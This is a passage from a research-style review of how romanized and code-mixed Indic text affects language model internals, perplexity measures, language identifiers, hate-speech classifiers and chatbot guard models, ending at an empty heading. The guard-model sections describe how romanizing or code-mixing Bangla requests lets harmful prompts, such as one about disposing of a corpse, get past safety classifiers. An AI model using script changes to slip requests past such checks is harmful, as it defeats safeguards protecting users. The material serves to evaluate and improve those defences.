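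*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) describes a corpus, published in October 2026, that includes romanized text in 12 Indian languages. Its developers translated English documents into native script, then used the language model Gemma-4-31B-it to convert a subset to Latin letters. They used two steps because translating directly into romanized text left more English untranslated and produced more invented content.

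This gives a model more romanized text to learn from, but the text is less varied than real messages, because every document starts out in English and a single model generates all the spellings. A model that has learned one spelling of each word may still do poorly on the other spellings people use.

### Script-specific units in Llama and Gemma

Even if two written forms share no tokens, a model might represent them similarly in its later layers. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, looked for this in four open models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The number before the B is the parameter count in billions.

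They ran the same 997 sentences in 11 languages through each model and recorded how often each neuron was active in each language. To find neurons associated with particular languages, they scaled each neuron's activation rates to add up to 1 and calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Here pₖ is the share for language k. Low entropy means the neuron's activity is concentrated in a few languages. In a simplified case with four languages, a neuron active on 60% of Hindi tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other three languages has an entropy of about 0.40. A neuron active on 30% of tokens in each of the four has the maximum entropy, 1.39. After discarding neurons that were rarely active in any language, the researchers kept the 1% with the lowest entropy.

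They repeated the procedure with romanized versions of the sentences and compared the two sets of neurons using Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. They did the same with features from sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activity into simpler components. The paper calls both neurons and features "units".

The Jaccard similarity between the native and romanized units of the same language was typically below 0.3. The overlap between romanized and English units was close to zero. Shuffling the words of a sentence changed the units much less, with a similarity of about 0.6. The researchers conclude that these units respond mainly to written form rather than language.

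The separation persisted in the larger models but was weaker. Average Jaccard similarity was about 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. For two sets of equal size, this means each set shares about 20% of its units with the other in the 1B model and 40% in the 8B model. The paper's description, "near-disjoint", fits the 1B model better than the 8B model.

The selection method also limits what one can conclude from the overlap. It selects units that are active mainly in particular languages, so it leaves out units that respond to a meaning in any language, which one would expect the two forms to share. The researchers also ranked romanized Hindi against other romanized languages rather than against the native-script texts, so some units may have dropped off the list only because the comparison changed.

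The neurons associated only with native-script Hindi affect what the models write. The researchers replaced these neurons' activity with its average on English text. In Llama-3-8B, this multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 7.7, where higher perplexity means the model predicts text less well. Doing the same to random neurons barely changed it. In Llama-3.2-1B, the replacement often made the model switch from Hindi to English. These results are evidence that the neurons help set the language and script of the output, which is different from understanding the input.

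Separate units need not mean that a model fails to understand. The researchers had the models translate both forms into English and scored the results by their similarity to reference translations, with higher scores being better:

| Language | Llama-3-8B, native | Llama-3-8B, romanized | Gemma-2-9B, native | Gemma-2-9B, romanized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russian | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
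| Hindi | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Bengali | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The Russian results support the paper's argument that the units can stay separate even when a model understands both written forms. The results for the other languages support it less well. Verma and colleagues say the scores rule out a lack of training data as the cause of the low overlap, but the fall from 0.68 to 0.19 in Urdu strongly suggests that the model has seen too little romanized Urdu.

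Some of that drop may come from the test text. A rule-based program, the ICU Transliterator, produced the romanized sentences, and its output differs from what people type. For यह, which Hindi speakers write as *ye* or *yeh*, it gives *yaha*. Urdu script usually leaves out short vowels, and a program that converts letter by letter can't restore them. The models might do better on ordinary romanized messages, which include the vowels, or they might do worse because the spelling varies.

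### Why a 480-fold difference in perplexity is misleading

Rajapakse and Weerasinghe report an apparently far larger gap between written forms. They tested 24 open models on 500 Sinhala sentences, each written in both Sinhala script and Latin letters, and on 500 other sentences that mixed the two. Pythia-410M had a perplexity of 2.58 on Sinhala script and 1,245 on Latin letters, about 480 times as high. The median ratio across the models was 312.

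Perplexity is calculated from the probability that a model gives to each token of a text, based on the tokens before it:

Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 1,245 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 1,245 equally likely tokens. But this is an average per token, and the researchers used each model's own tokenizer. If native-script tokens are fragments of a letter and romanized tokens are groups of letters, the two averages are taken over units of different lengths.

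To see how much this could matter, assume that every Sinhala character takes three byte tokens and that every romanized token covers three letters. Both figures are illustrative assumptions, not measurements. The cost of predicting a token, in units called nats, is the natural logarithm of the perplexity:

- Native script: 3 × ln 2.58 ≈ 3 × 0.95 ≈ 2.8 nats per character
- Romanized: ln 1,245 ÷ 3 ≈ 7.13 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.4 nats per letter

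On these assumptions, the romanized text is slightly easier to predict. The native-script perplexity is so low because the first two of each Sinhala character's three bytes are easy to predict. The first is always 224, and the second is either 182 or 183. A model could predict these two almost perfectly, do no better on the third than a random choice among 17 letters, and still have a perplexity of 2.58.

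The result is sensitive to the second assumption. The loss per letter is the same for both forms if romanized tokens average 2.5 letters. The three words whose pieces Rajapakse and Weerasinghe list (*bath*, *uyanawa* and *gewamu*) have 17 letters in eight tokens, or about 2.1 letters per token. At that rate, the total loss for *amma bath uyanawa* would be about 36% higher in the romanized version than in the native version. Romanized Sinhala may well be harder for these models, but the published perplexities don't establish that, let alone that it is hundreds of times harder.

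Other results in the study also look like tokenizer effects. Pythia-410M, one of the smallest models tested, had the best perplexity on native script, ahead of Llama-3.1-8B, while Gemma-7B had the worst, at 21.14. The researchers credit Pythia's training and tokenizer design, but a model that reads Sinhala one byte at a time will get a low perplexity without knowing much Sinhala. Gemma's vocabulary is about five times as large as Pythia's, so its tokens may cover more text and be harder to predict.

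Perplexity on mixed text was typically only twice as high as on native script. Rajapakse and Weerasinghe suggest that the native-script words anchor the model's predictions, but averaging over tokens could produce the same result. Pythia scored 4.92 on mixed text. Under the assumptions above, averaging would give that score if only 10% of the tokens were romanized, and those tokens would contain about half of the letters.

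A fairer comparison would use the total loss over all the tokens in each version of a sentence. This would be easy to do because the sentence pairs are public. The problem also affects filters that treat high perplexity as a sign of an attack, because they could flag ordinary romanized messages.

### Whether a harm boundary carries over

Safety training teaches a model to connect some internal patterns with a refusal or an "unsafe" label. If a harmful request in another written form produces similar patterns, the model should refuse or flag it too. If the patterns differ too much, the model may miss it, even if any human reader would recognize the request as the same. The partial overlap that Verma and colleagues found makes either outcome possible, so developers have to test a trained classifier on each form.

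A chatbot that can't read a request can't do much to help with it. The greater danger is a model that understands the request well enough to answer but doesn't connect it with the refusals it learned in another written form. Llama-3-8B translates romanized Russian well despite using largely separate units for it, which suggests that this is possible.

Verma and colleagues propose that such separation could help explain why changing a prompt's language or script sometimes changes a model's safety behavior, but they did not test this on harmful requests. A direct test would take requests that a model refuses in native script but answers in romanized form, alter the script-specific units, and check whether the refusals return. No study cited here has traced a safety failure to these units, and scarce training data or unfamiliar spellings could cause the same failures.

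## Word lists, language identification and hate-speech classifiers on social platforms

A post on a social platform may go through four checks: a word list, a program that identifies its language, a classifier for that language and a human moderator. Platforms connect these steps differently, and some use a single multilingual classifier, but later steps usually depend on earlier ones. *Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) describes a Facebook tool that scored posts for how likely they were to break its rules on terrorism. Facebook could automatically remove posts with very high scores, and moderators reviewed the less certain cases, highest scores first. If a hateful post gets a low score because the software doesn't recognize its spelling, a moderator will probably see it only if a user reports it.

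### Word lists

Exact matching compares each whole word in a post with the entries on a list, so it misses any spelling that is not on the list. Substring matching looks for an entry anywhere in the text, including inside longer words, so it also flags harmless words that contain an entry.

The Hindi word संपूर्ण ("complete"), which Urdu shares, is spelled in several ways in Latin letters. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* lists four that people have used: *sampoorn*, *samporan*, *sampuran* and *sumpoorn*. They differ in the first vowel (*a* or *u*), the second vowel (*oo*, *o* or *u*) and whether there is an *a* before the *n*. Combining these options gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 plausible spellings, and an exact-match list would have to include all of them to be sure of finding the word. A substring filter for the English word "porn" would flag two of the 12, *samporn* and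 *sumporn*.

A slur can be spelled in as many ways as a harmless word. *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media* (Bhatia and Elswah, 2025) reports that the largest crowdsourced list of slurs in Indian languages, maintained by the organization Tattle, has over 600 words. At 12 spellings each, 600 words would need 7,200 entries, though Tattle keeps adding misspellings and code-mixed terms. Tamil also builds long words by joining shorter ones, so exact matching would miss a slur with something attached to it.

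Facebook ran into the opposite problem in Myanmar in May 2017, when it began removing posts that contained *kalar*, a slur common in posts against the Rohingya. Traditional Burmese writing has no spaces between words (Nkemelu, Shah and colleagues, 2022, *Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts*), so a filter has to either work out where each word begins and ends or search for substrings. The first five of the ten code points in ကုလားထိုင် (*kalar htaing*, "chair") spell the slur, so a substring search for the slur also matches the word for "chair".

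Rappler reported that Facebook had temporarily barred dozens of users. One of them, Yarzar Soe-Oo, had joked about eating Indian bean soup (*kalar pal hin*) while sitting in a chair. Another, Aung Kaung Myat, could not post for 24 hours after writing that Facebook was deleting posts containing the word *kalar*. The names of lentils and a spicy chili also contain the word, according to WIRED's *How Facebook’s Rise Fueled Chaos and Confusion in Myanmar*. Global Voices' *Facebook Bans Racist Word ‘Kalar’ in Myanmar, Triggers Collateral Censorship* (2017) reports that users then started putting the word in innocent sentences to see if Facebook would remove them.

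Encoding did not cause these mistakes, since *kalar* has the same code points in Zawgyi and Unicode. It is less clear whether software or people made them. Frontier Myanmar's *On social media, cleaning up isn’t easy* says that Facebook's algorithms flag questionable words and its reviewers decide whether to remove them, but that the company had too few reviewers proficient in Burmese. Either the software removed these posts without review, or reviewers approved the removal of posts they couldn't read properly. EFF's *Who Owns a Word?* points out that Richard Allan, a Facebook vice president, wrote that same year that judging a word requires context. The news reports establish that Facebook removed harmless posts, but not how many, so they don't give a false alarm rate.

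### Language identification

A platform with a separate classifier for each language has to identify a post's language first. This is easy when Hindi is written in Devanagari and Urdu in Perso-Arabic script, because the two scripts have no letters in common. It is harder when both are written in Latin letters, because they then share an alphabet and many words. For example, all four attested Latin spellings of the word for "complete" occur in both languages.

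Madhani, Khapra and Kunchukuttan (2023), in *Bhasha-Abhijnaanam*, built IndicLID, an identifier for India's 22 constitutionally listed languages, because the public tools they reviewed couldn't recognize romanized Indian text. The one exception was CLD3, which recognized romanized Hindi. IndicLID works in up to three steps:

1. It counts the Latin letters in the text. If they make up more than half, it uses its romanized model, and otherwise its native-script model.
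2. The romanized model, a fast linear classifier, picks the most likely language from short sequences of letters.
3. If that model gives its choice a probability of 0.6 or less, a slower language model decides instead.

The researchers tested it on sentences in native script, the work of human romanizers, and a version of the romanized test that a program had produced. A Google team reported better results on the human-romanized sentences in 2025:

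| Test sentences | Identifier | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Native script | IndicLID, 2023 | 98.6% |
| Romanized by people | IndicLID, 2023 | 80.4% |
| Romanized by a program | IndicLID, 2023 | 96.0% |
| Romanized by people | Google's best model, 2025 | 92.2% |

IndicLID did much better on the program's spellings because the same program had romanized its training data, always spelling a given word the same way. The Google team instead sampled from several likely spellings of each word, which made the training data more like real writing, and added some romanized text from the web. Together these changes cut the error rate from 19.6% to 7.8%.

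The results differed widely between languages. On a development set of 11 languages, training on varied spellings raised the share of Hindi sentences that the model recognized as Hindi from 59.9% to 85.7%. For Urdu the share rose from 42.8% to 64.6%, so the improved model still mislabeled more than a third of the Urdu sentences.

The language of real posts is probably harder to identify than that of the test sentences, most of which come from Wikipedia. Madhani and colleagues warn that their benchmark contains mostly clean text, without the code-mixing and errors of everyday writing. IndicLID was least accurate on texts under 10 words, and social media comments are often that short. Platforms may be able to partly compensate by using other information, such as a user's location or language settings.

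Speed matters too, because platforms have to process so many posts. IndicLID could label about 30,000 native-script sentences per second but only 10 romanized ones, since its slower model had to handle the uncertain cases. The Google result is encouraging because, with varied training data, a fast linear model slightly outperformed a large neural one, at 92.2% against 91.8%.

A wrong language label can send a post to a classifier that wasn't trained on its language. If the identifier labels a hateful post in romanized Urdu as English, an English classifier may not flag it. If the identifier can't determine the language, the post may not go to any classifier. Suppose an Urdu classifier catches 80% of the hateful posts it receives, but only 64.6% of Urdu posts reach it and the other classifiers catch none of the rest. The system then catches about 52% of hateful Urdu posts, but a test of the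 Urdu classifier alone would still show 80%.

Identification errors also affect future systems. Developers often discard web pages when an identifier labels their language with low confidence. This is one reason training corpora contain so little romanized text, which leaves less of it for training the next identifier.

### Classifiers tested on posts that people wrote themselves

*Hate Speech and Offensive Language Detection in Bengali* (Das, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that a hate-speech classifier can fail on text in a script it wasn't trained on. The researchers collected 5,071 tweets in Bengali script and 5,107 in romanized Bengali, many of which also contained English. Annotators labeled each tweet hateful, offensive or normal. The researchers then trained several models on one script and tested them on the other.

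They scored the models by macro-F1. For each label, precision is the share of items given that label that deserve it, and recall is the share of items deserving the label that get it. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. These are the scores on the romanized tweets:

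| Model | Trained on romanized tweets | Trained on Bengali script only | Bengali script, then 384 romanized tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XLM-R | 0.805 | 0.230 | 0.668 |
| m-BERT | 0.789 | 0.390 | 0.692 |
| MuRIL | 0.788 | 0.269 | 0.751 |
| IndicBERT | 0.793 | 0.319 | 0.462 |

XLM-R was the best model on Bengali script, scoring 0.803, but when trained only on Bengali script it scored 0.230 on romanized tweets. That is barely better than the score of about 0.22 that a program would get by calling every tweet normal, since about half of the romanized tweets are normal. Models trained on romanized tweets also did badly on Bengali script, with a best score of 0.414.

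This was not a paired test, because the two sets contain different tweets. But the romanized tweets weren't inherently harder, since models trained on such tweets did about as well as in Bengali script. A change of source can also lower scores within the same script. When Das and colleagues tested XLM-R on their own Bengali-script tweets, it scored 0.843 after training on their data and 0.646 after training on someone else's Bengali-script dataset. That drop is far smaller than the one between scripts, although the numbers aren't directly comparable because this comparison used only two labels.

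MuRIL's developers had included romanized text in its general training, but it still scored only 0.269 without labeled romanized examples. It then improved the most after training on 128 of them for each label. The earlier exposure to romanized text apparently didn't enable MuRIL to transfer the distinction between hateful and normal text across scripts, but did help it learn that distinction more quickly.

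For *Offensive Language Identification in Transliterated and Code-Mixed Bangla*, Raihan, Tanmoy and colleagues (2023) labeled 5,000 Bangla Facebook comments written in Latin letters, 2,041 of which included at least one English word. They used 4,000 comments to train models and 1,000 to test them. The best models were fBERT and HateBERT, both based on English models specialized in abusive language, with an F1 of 0.72. Google's Perspective API, a free tool for detecting offensive comments, scored 0.51 without training on the comments. Bangla-BERT, XLM-R and RoBERTa were trained on them but scored 0.41 or 0.42.

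Perspective probably did somewhat better than assigning the most common label to every comment, although the paper's figures suggest it did worse. The paper gives the single-label method a score of 0.57, but a program that uses only one of two labels can't have a macro-F1 above 0.5, so 0.57 looks like its accuracy. If 57% of the test comments had the most common label, the method's F1, weighted by how common each label is, would be 0.41. The three models at 0.41 or 0.42 had probably learned to give nearly every comment the same label, which suggests that their training failed, not that they can't handle romanized Bangla. XLM-R did well on it in the other studies.

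The largest of these datasets is *BanTH* (Haider, Shifat and colleagues, 2024), with 37,350 romanized Bangla comments from 26 YouTube channels. The paper's best model, trained on these comments, had a macro-F1 of 0.774 for separating hate from everything else, and XLM-R scored almost as high. Extra general training on 243,000 romanized Bangla texts raised m-BERT's score by 0.024 but slightly lowered XLM-R's.

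GPT-4o, prompted to classify the comments without training on them, had a macro-F1 of 0.70. Asking it to translate the comments into standard Bangla or English first made almost no difference. Its accuracy was 74.3%, but a program that flagged nothing would have scored about 72.5%, because that share of the comments is not hateful. General-purpose models have improved a lot since GPT-4o, so these figures are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

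The Bangla results suggest that a classifier can learn to handle romanized posts reasonably well from labeled examples but may be nearly useless without them. Even the better scores may be too high because of how the posts were collected. Das and colleagues searched for tweets containing terms on a list, Raihan and colleagues searched for offensive words that a program had converted to Latin letters, and Haider and colleagues used a dictionary to filter out other languages. All three methods favor spellings that software already recognizes, so the datasets probably contain too few of the unusual spellings that cause the most trouble.

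Collecting enough posts can be difficult in any script. Nkemelu and colleagues worked with eight people in Myanmar before the 2020 election and ended up with 226 hateful Burmese posts. Facebook's terms did not allow them to share the data.

Elswah's evidence on Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters, comes from interviews instead of test scores. Arabizi writers use digits for some Arabic sounds and may spell the word "Arabizi" itself as *3rabizi*. A filter that treats digits as disguised English letters might read the 3 as an *e*, giving *erabizi*. Elswah reports that the datasets for Moroccan, Algerian and Tunisian Arabic have too few examples of Arabizi and of switching between languages to train classifiers well. A researcher at a social media company also said that models for Moroccan and Algerian Arabic did worse than those for Modern Standard Arabic, but gave no figures.

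### Human review and what users report

Elswah's work is one of four studies by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a US nonprofit, on moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. The researchers interviewed people inside and outside the companies and surveyed users. Their findings are useful because outsiders can rarely observe human review, but they rest on testimony and don't measure how often moderators make mistakes.

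For Tamil, Bhatia and Elswah conducted 17 interviews and surveyed 147 frequent social media users in India and Sri Lanka. Interviewees said that Tamil speakers often write in Latin letters and mix in English, as in *konjam matter iruku* ("there's a bit of a problem"). They said people use Latin letters mainly because Tamil keyboards are hard to find. Staff at large US platforms said that the companies often assign posts to reviewers regardless of language. The reviewer may see only a machine translation into English, sometimes with no indication of the original language.

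Translation can lose information that a moderator needs. Das and colleagues translated their Bengali-script tweets into English with Google Translate and trained classifiers on the translations. The best macro-F1 fell from 0.803 to 0.764. The loss is modest, but it was measured only for classifiers and on standard script, and translation software may do worse on romanized or code-mixed posts.

Reviewers who know a language may not know the dialect of a post. Moderators at TikTok and Meta told Elswah that they received posts from anywhere in the Arab world regardless of their own dialect, which often led to errors. The word قرعة, for example, means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. Moderators also had little time to look things up. One at TikTok reviewed about 170 videos a day, with between 20 seconds and a minute for each. Companies that label training data also assign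 Arabic speakers from any country to any dialect, so classifiers trained on those labels probably make some of the same mistakes.

Users in both studies complained that platforms missed abuse and wrongly removed posts. A Tamil journalist told Bhatia and Elswah that platforms had found no violation in Tamil death threats, yet had removed the journalist's own screenshots of abusive messages. Of the 110 Tamil survey respondents who had reported a post, 69 were dissatisfied with the response. In the Maghreb survey, about half of those who had reported something were dissatisfied. We can't calculate miss rates from these figures, because some of the reported posts may not have broken the rules and neither survey was a random sample of users.

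Some users change how they write because they expect filters to treat them unfairly. Elswah gives the example of جمعة مباركة ("blessed Friday"), which users write without its dots and with the letters stretched out. The spelling is meant to evade filters, but the message is a harmless greeting. A filter that took such spelling as a sign of bad intent would treat these users as unfairly as they expected.

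The surveys also offer little direct evidence that language is the main cause of wrongful removals. Bhatia and Elswah asked 83 Tamil speakers why a platform had removed or restricted their posts. Fifty-five said it was to silence their opinion, and only one said the platform didn't understand their language. But users who get no explanation can't know whether the software misread their posts.

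## Guard models that screen requests to chatbots

Das and colleagues found that hate-speech classifiers trained on Bengali script did badly on romanized tweets, but the tweets in the two scripts were different, so script may not explain the whole gap. In October 2026, Kabir and colleagues avoided that problem by giving nine existing systems the same Bangla chatbot requests in three written forms. They then trained their own guard model, BanglaShield, on all three forms.

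### How the test pairs its prompts

The corpus has 10,245 prompts from six sources. Five are collections of safety-test prompts, mostly translated or adapted from English, and the sixth supplies the product complaints rewritten as customer-support requests. Every prompt is labeled safe, offensive, harmful or severe. The researchers used 7,172 prompts for training, 1,024 for choosing the best version of their classifier and 2,049 for testing. Of the test prompts, 698 are safe, 314 offensive, 538 harmful and 499 severe.

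Each prompt appears in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in a code-mixed version. All three versions have the same label and are in the same part of the corpus, so the classifier is never tested on a different version of a prompt it was trained on.

A language model romanized the prompts, with instructions to change only the script. The code-mixed versions took three steps:

1. A translation model translated the whole prompt into English (60% of prompts), Hindi (25%) or Urdu (15%).
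2. A second program matched the Bangla words with their translations.
3. The researchers' code replaced a random 35–50% of the matched words with the translations and kept the Bangla word order.

Words without a match stayed in Bangla, and on average the code replaced 40% of the words. One of the safe prompts complains about a product's durability and asks how to get help from the seller. These are some of its words, in order, in each form:

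| Meaning | Bangla script | Romanized | Code-mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dissatisfied | অসন্তুষ্ট | osontushto | Unsatisfied |
| seller | বিক্রেতার | bikretar | seller |
| to | কাছে | kache | কাছে |
| how | কীভাবে | kibhabe | কীভাবে |
| help | সহায়তা | sohayota | for |
| shall I ask | চাইব | chaibo | চাইব |

The romanized version is readable, but nobody would write the code-mixed one. The code replaced the Bangla word for "help" with *for*, and *seller* lacks the ending that the next word requires.

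### Miss rates in the three forms

Six of the nine systems are general-purpose language models that the researchers asked to classify the prompts. The other three, PolyGuard, IndicGuard and Llama Guard 3, are guard models. PolyGuard covers 17 languages, but not Bangla. Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) built IndicGuard for English and ten South Asian languages, including Bangla. The table gives the share of the 1,351 unsafe prompts that each system labeled safe.

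| System | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8% | 37.7% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4% | 47.3% | 49.1% |
| TigerLLM | 47.6% | 49.6% | 67.4% |
| Command A+ | 49.2% | 57.9% | 87.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2% | 46.8% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8% | 55.5% | 61.2% |
| Average of the six language models | 47.0% | 49.1% | 63.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
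| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |

Romanization raised the six language models' average miss rate by 16.4 points, or by 12.0 points without Command A+. Gemma 4's miss rate barely changed, so a large increase isn't inevitable. The miss rate of TigerLLM, which was built specially for Bangla, rose more than most. The six models also gave appropriate answers less often when requests were romanized. All six are small or older models, and the strongest current ones may do better.

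Code-mixing had a much smaller effect on average, though it could matter a lot for a single prompt. All six language models flagged a Bangla-script request for help disposing of a corpse, but five classified the code-mixed version as safe. The share of words replaced made little difference. Accuracy was 1.5 to 2.0 points lower than in Bangla script, whether under 38% or over 46% of the words were replaced.

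PolyGuard and IndicGuard were the best existing guards on prompts in Bangla script, but their miss rates roughly doubled on romanized prompts. PolyGuard's training data includes no Bangla, according to Kabir and colleagues. It still caught about two thirds of the unsafe prompts in Bangla script, nearly as many as IndicGuard, which was trained on thousands of Bangla examples. PolyGuard's training in other languages apparently helped it with Bangla script, but much less with romanized Bangla.

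Llama Guard 3 seems to be the exception, since it missed fewer unsafe prompts after romanization. The next table compares all three guards on missed severe prompts and false alarms.

| Guard | Severe prompts missed, Bangla script | Severe prompts missed, romanized | False alarm rate, Bangla script | False alarm rate, romanized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard 3 | 36.5% | 36.9% | 1.0% | 19.8% |
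| PolyGuard | 16.2% | 44.5% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| IndicGuard | 16.4% | 51.5% | 10.6% | 4.7% |

Romanization made Llama Guard 3 flag more prompts of every kind except severe ones. It caught about 74 more unsafe prompts than it did in Bangla script, but it also flagged about 131 more safe ones, and its overall accuracy fell from 61.9% to 59.1%. Nearly all requests in real use are harmless, so the change would be far worse there than it looks from the miss rate alone. IndicGuard flagged fewer prompts of every kind when they were romanized, so it missed more unsafe ones but also raised fewer false alarms. Judging how romanization affects a guard model therefore requires both its miss rate and its false alarm rate.

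### Counting the prompts that change

Average scores don't show how often a system changes its label for an individual prompt. GPT-4.1 mini chose the correct label out of four for 47.0% of prompts in Bangla script and 43.8% in romanized form, a drop of only 3.2 points. But it went from right to wrong on 6.3% of the prompts and from wrong to right on 3.1%, so romanization changed whether its label was correct on nearly a tenth of the test set.

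McNemar's test checks whether such a difference could easily be chance. It ignores prompts that the model got right in both forms or wrong in both forms. If the written form made no difference, the remaining prompts should split about evenly between the two directions. The test measures how uneven the split is:

χ² = (|a − b| − 1)² ÷ (a + b)

Here a is the number of prompts that went from right to wrong, and b the number that went from wrong to right. For GPT-4.1 mini the percentages correspond to about 129 and 64 prompts:

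χ² = (65 − 1)² ÷ 193 ≈ 21.2

A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the loss is very unlikely to be a fluke. For Gemma 4 the counts are about 64 and 49, which gives only 1.7. Gemma 4's labels changed on some prompts, but almost as often for the better as for the worse.

These flips are counted across all four labels, so not all of them would let a request through. Most operators, for example, would still block a severe prompt that a model downgrades to harmful. The guards were also unstable with only two labels, safe and unsafe. PolyGuard was right in all three forms for 53.8% of the prompts, IndicGuard for 48.6% and Llama Guard 3 for 44.7%.

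### Training on one form or on all three

Kabir and colleagues also tested a fix. They trained classifiers on each written form separately and then on all three together, starting from MuRIL, the small multilingual model that Das and colleagues also used. They scored the results by macro-F1, which here is the average of the F1 scores for the four labels. In Bangla script, the BanglaShield classifier trained on all three forms scored 98.1 for safe prompts, 85.5 for offensive, 82.9 for harmful and 84.9 for severe, for a macro-F1 of 87.8. TigerLLM never used the label "severe", so it scored 0 for that label and only 33.0 overall.

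| Tested on | Trained on Bangla script | Trained on code-mixed | Trained on romanized | Trained on all three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 81.2 | 44.7 | 87.8 |
| Code-mixed | 76.3 | 85.9 | 34.6 | 88.3 |
| Romanized | 39.4 | 42.9 | 80.2 | 84.4 |

Training on Bangla script carried over fairly well to code-mixed prompts, and vice versa, which is unsurprising because about 60% of the words in a code-mixed prompt are in Bangla script. Neither carried over to romanized prompts, and training on romanized prompts didn't carry over to the other two forms. Most code-mixed prompts contain English words in Latin letters, but those words gave the classifier little help with Bangla words in the same letters, so a classifier needs to learn the romanized words themselves.

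As in the study of Bengali tweets, MuRIL's earlier exposure to romanized text was not enough for it to apply what it had learned about harm in one script to the other. The classifier may rely partly on units tied to one script, like those Verma and colleagues found in larger models, but nobody has looked for such units in this classifier.

Training on all three forms worked better than training on only one, even when the test used that same form. The gain was 0.6 points in Bangla script and 4.2 points in romanized text. This suggests that adding romanized examples need not make a guard worse at standard script.

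Part of that gain may have come from the amount of training rather than the variety. The combined set has 21,516 examples, made up of three versions of the same 7,172 prompts, so it is three times the size of each single-form set. A fairer comparison would give all four classifiers the same number of examples. Kabir and colleagues conclude that training on romanized text and one of the other two forms is enough for stable results. That is plausible, since training on either Bangla script or code-mixed text carries over well to the other, but they report no classifier trained on just two forms.

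### Why real use would probably be harder

The BanglaShield classifier missed at most 1.0% of unsafe prompts in any form, while the best existing system missed at least 30%. In each form, BanglaShield's macro-F1 was 42.8 to 46.1 points higher than the best language model's. Several features of the test make these gaps larger than they would be in practice.

The first is that the researchers labeled the prompts by category instead of one by one. Their rules give every prompt in a category of a source dataset the same label. One dataset, XSafety, supplies 520 of the 1,351 unsafe test prompts, or 38%. The rules label all of its prompts on ethics and morality as offensive and all of those on mental health as harmful.

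*BanglaVeilGuard* also draws on XSafety but treats some questions on these topics as acceptable. Its examples of safe prompts include a question about how to balance privacy and the public interest online, and one about how to talk calmly to a friend who is always negative, which it says deserves a careful but helpful answer. If XSafety's two categories contain many prompts like these, some of the recorded misses are correct judgments.

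Both studies also treat prompt leaking, or getting a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, as unsafe. But one of the examples that *BanglaVeilGuard* labels unsafe is only a question about what protection the chatbot has against prompt leaking.

The language models' instructions named the four labels without defining them, whereas the BanglaShield classifier had learned these rules from thousands of examples. The language models labeled 18.2% of the XSafety prompts in Bangla script correctly, compared with 91.7% for BanglaShield. Much of that gap could come from different definitions of the labels.

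The average miss rate of 47.0% in Bangla script is therefore probably an overestimate. The rise to 63.4% is more reliable, because a questionable label is equally questionable in all three forms. PolyGuard and IndicGuard show the same pattern on the severe prompts, whose labels are the least open to dispute.

The safe prompts are a more serious problem. Of the 698, 576 are the templated product complaints, and BanglaShield labeled all 576 correctly in every form. Its published scores allow an estimate of how it did on the others. The F1 score for safe prompts depends on three counts:

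F1 = 2 × safe prompts labeled safe ÷ (2 × safe prompts labeled safe + misses + false alarms)

On romanized prompts this score was 97.9% and the miss rate was 0.4%, or about five prompts. Those figures imply about 24 false alarms:

F1 = 2 × 674 ÷ (2 × 674 + 5 + 24) ≈ 97.9%

The 24 false alarms are about 3.4% of all 698 safe prompts. But none were complaints, so they must all come from the other 122 prompts, where the rate is about 20%. The same calculation for Bangla script gives about 17 false alarms, or 14% of the 122. These 122 include deliberately ambiguous prompts, so ordinary questions might cause fewer false alarms. Still, a guard that flags close to one in five harmless questions would be hard to use.

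A classifier can also score well on this test by recognizing which source a prompt came from, because the complaints are all safe and three of the other five sources contain no safe prompts. BanglaShield's training and test data came from the same six sources, including the same complaint templates. The best check is LinguaSafe, the only large source with all four labels. BanglaShield's accuracy there was 78.3% in Bangla script and 72.8% in romanized text, still about twice that of the language models. A test on a source absent from the training data would be more convincing.

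Machine-made spelling probably inflates BanglaShield's scores too. The same language model romanized the training and test prompts, so the classifier could learn that model's spelling patterns. The language identifier IndicLID did much worse on sentences romanized by people than on the output of the program that romanized its training data, and BanglaShield might similarly lose accuracy on real messages. Nobody checked the romanized or code-mixed prompts by hand. The corpus also has no prompts that mix romanized Bangla with English, although that mixture was common in the Facebook comments that Raihan and colleagues collected.

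Finally, Kabir and colleagues trained the classifier only once. They estimate that romanization lowers BanglaShield's score by 3.5 points, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 5.0. The interval reflects only the choice of test prompts, and a second training run could give a somewhat different result.

A classifier that scores 87.2 on one form and 39.4 on another has a real weakness, and more lenient labels wouldn't remove it. The training experiment still shows clearly that adding romanized examples to the training data helps, though how much it would help with the messages people actually send is unknown.

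### A second Bangla guard

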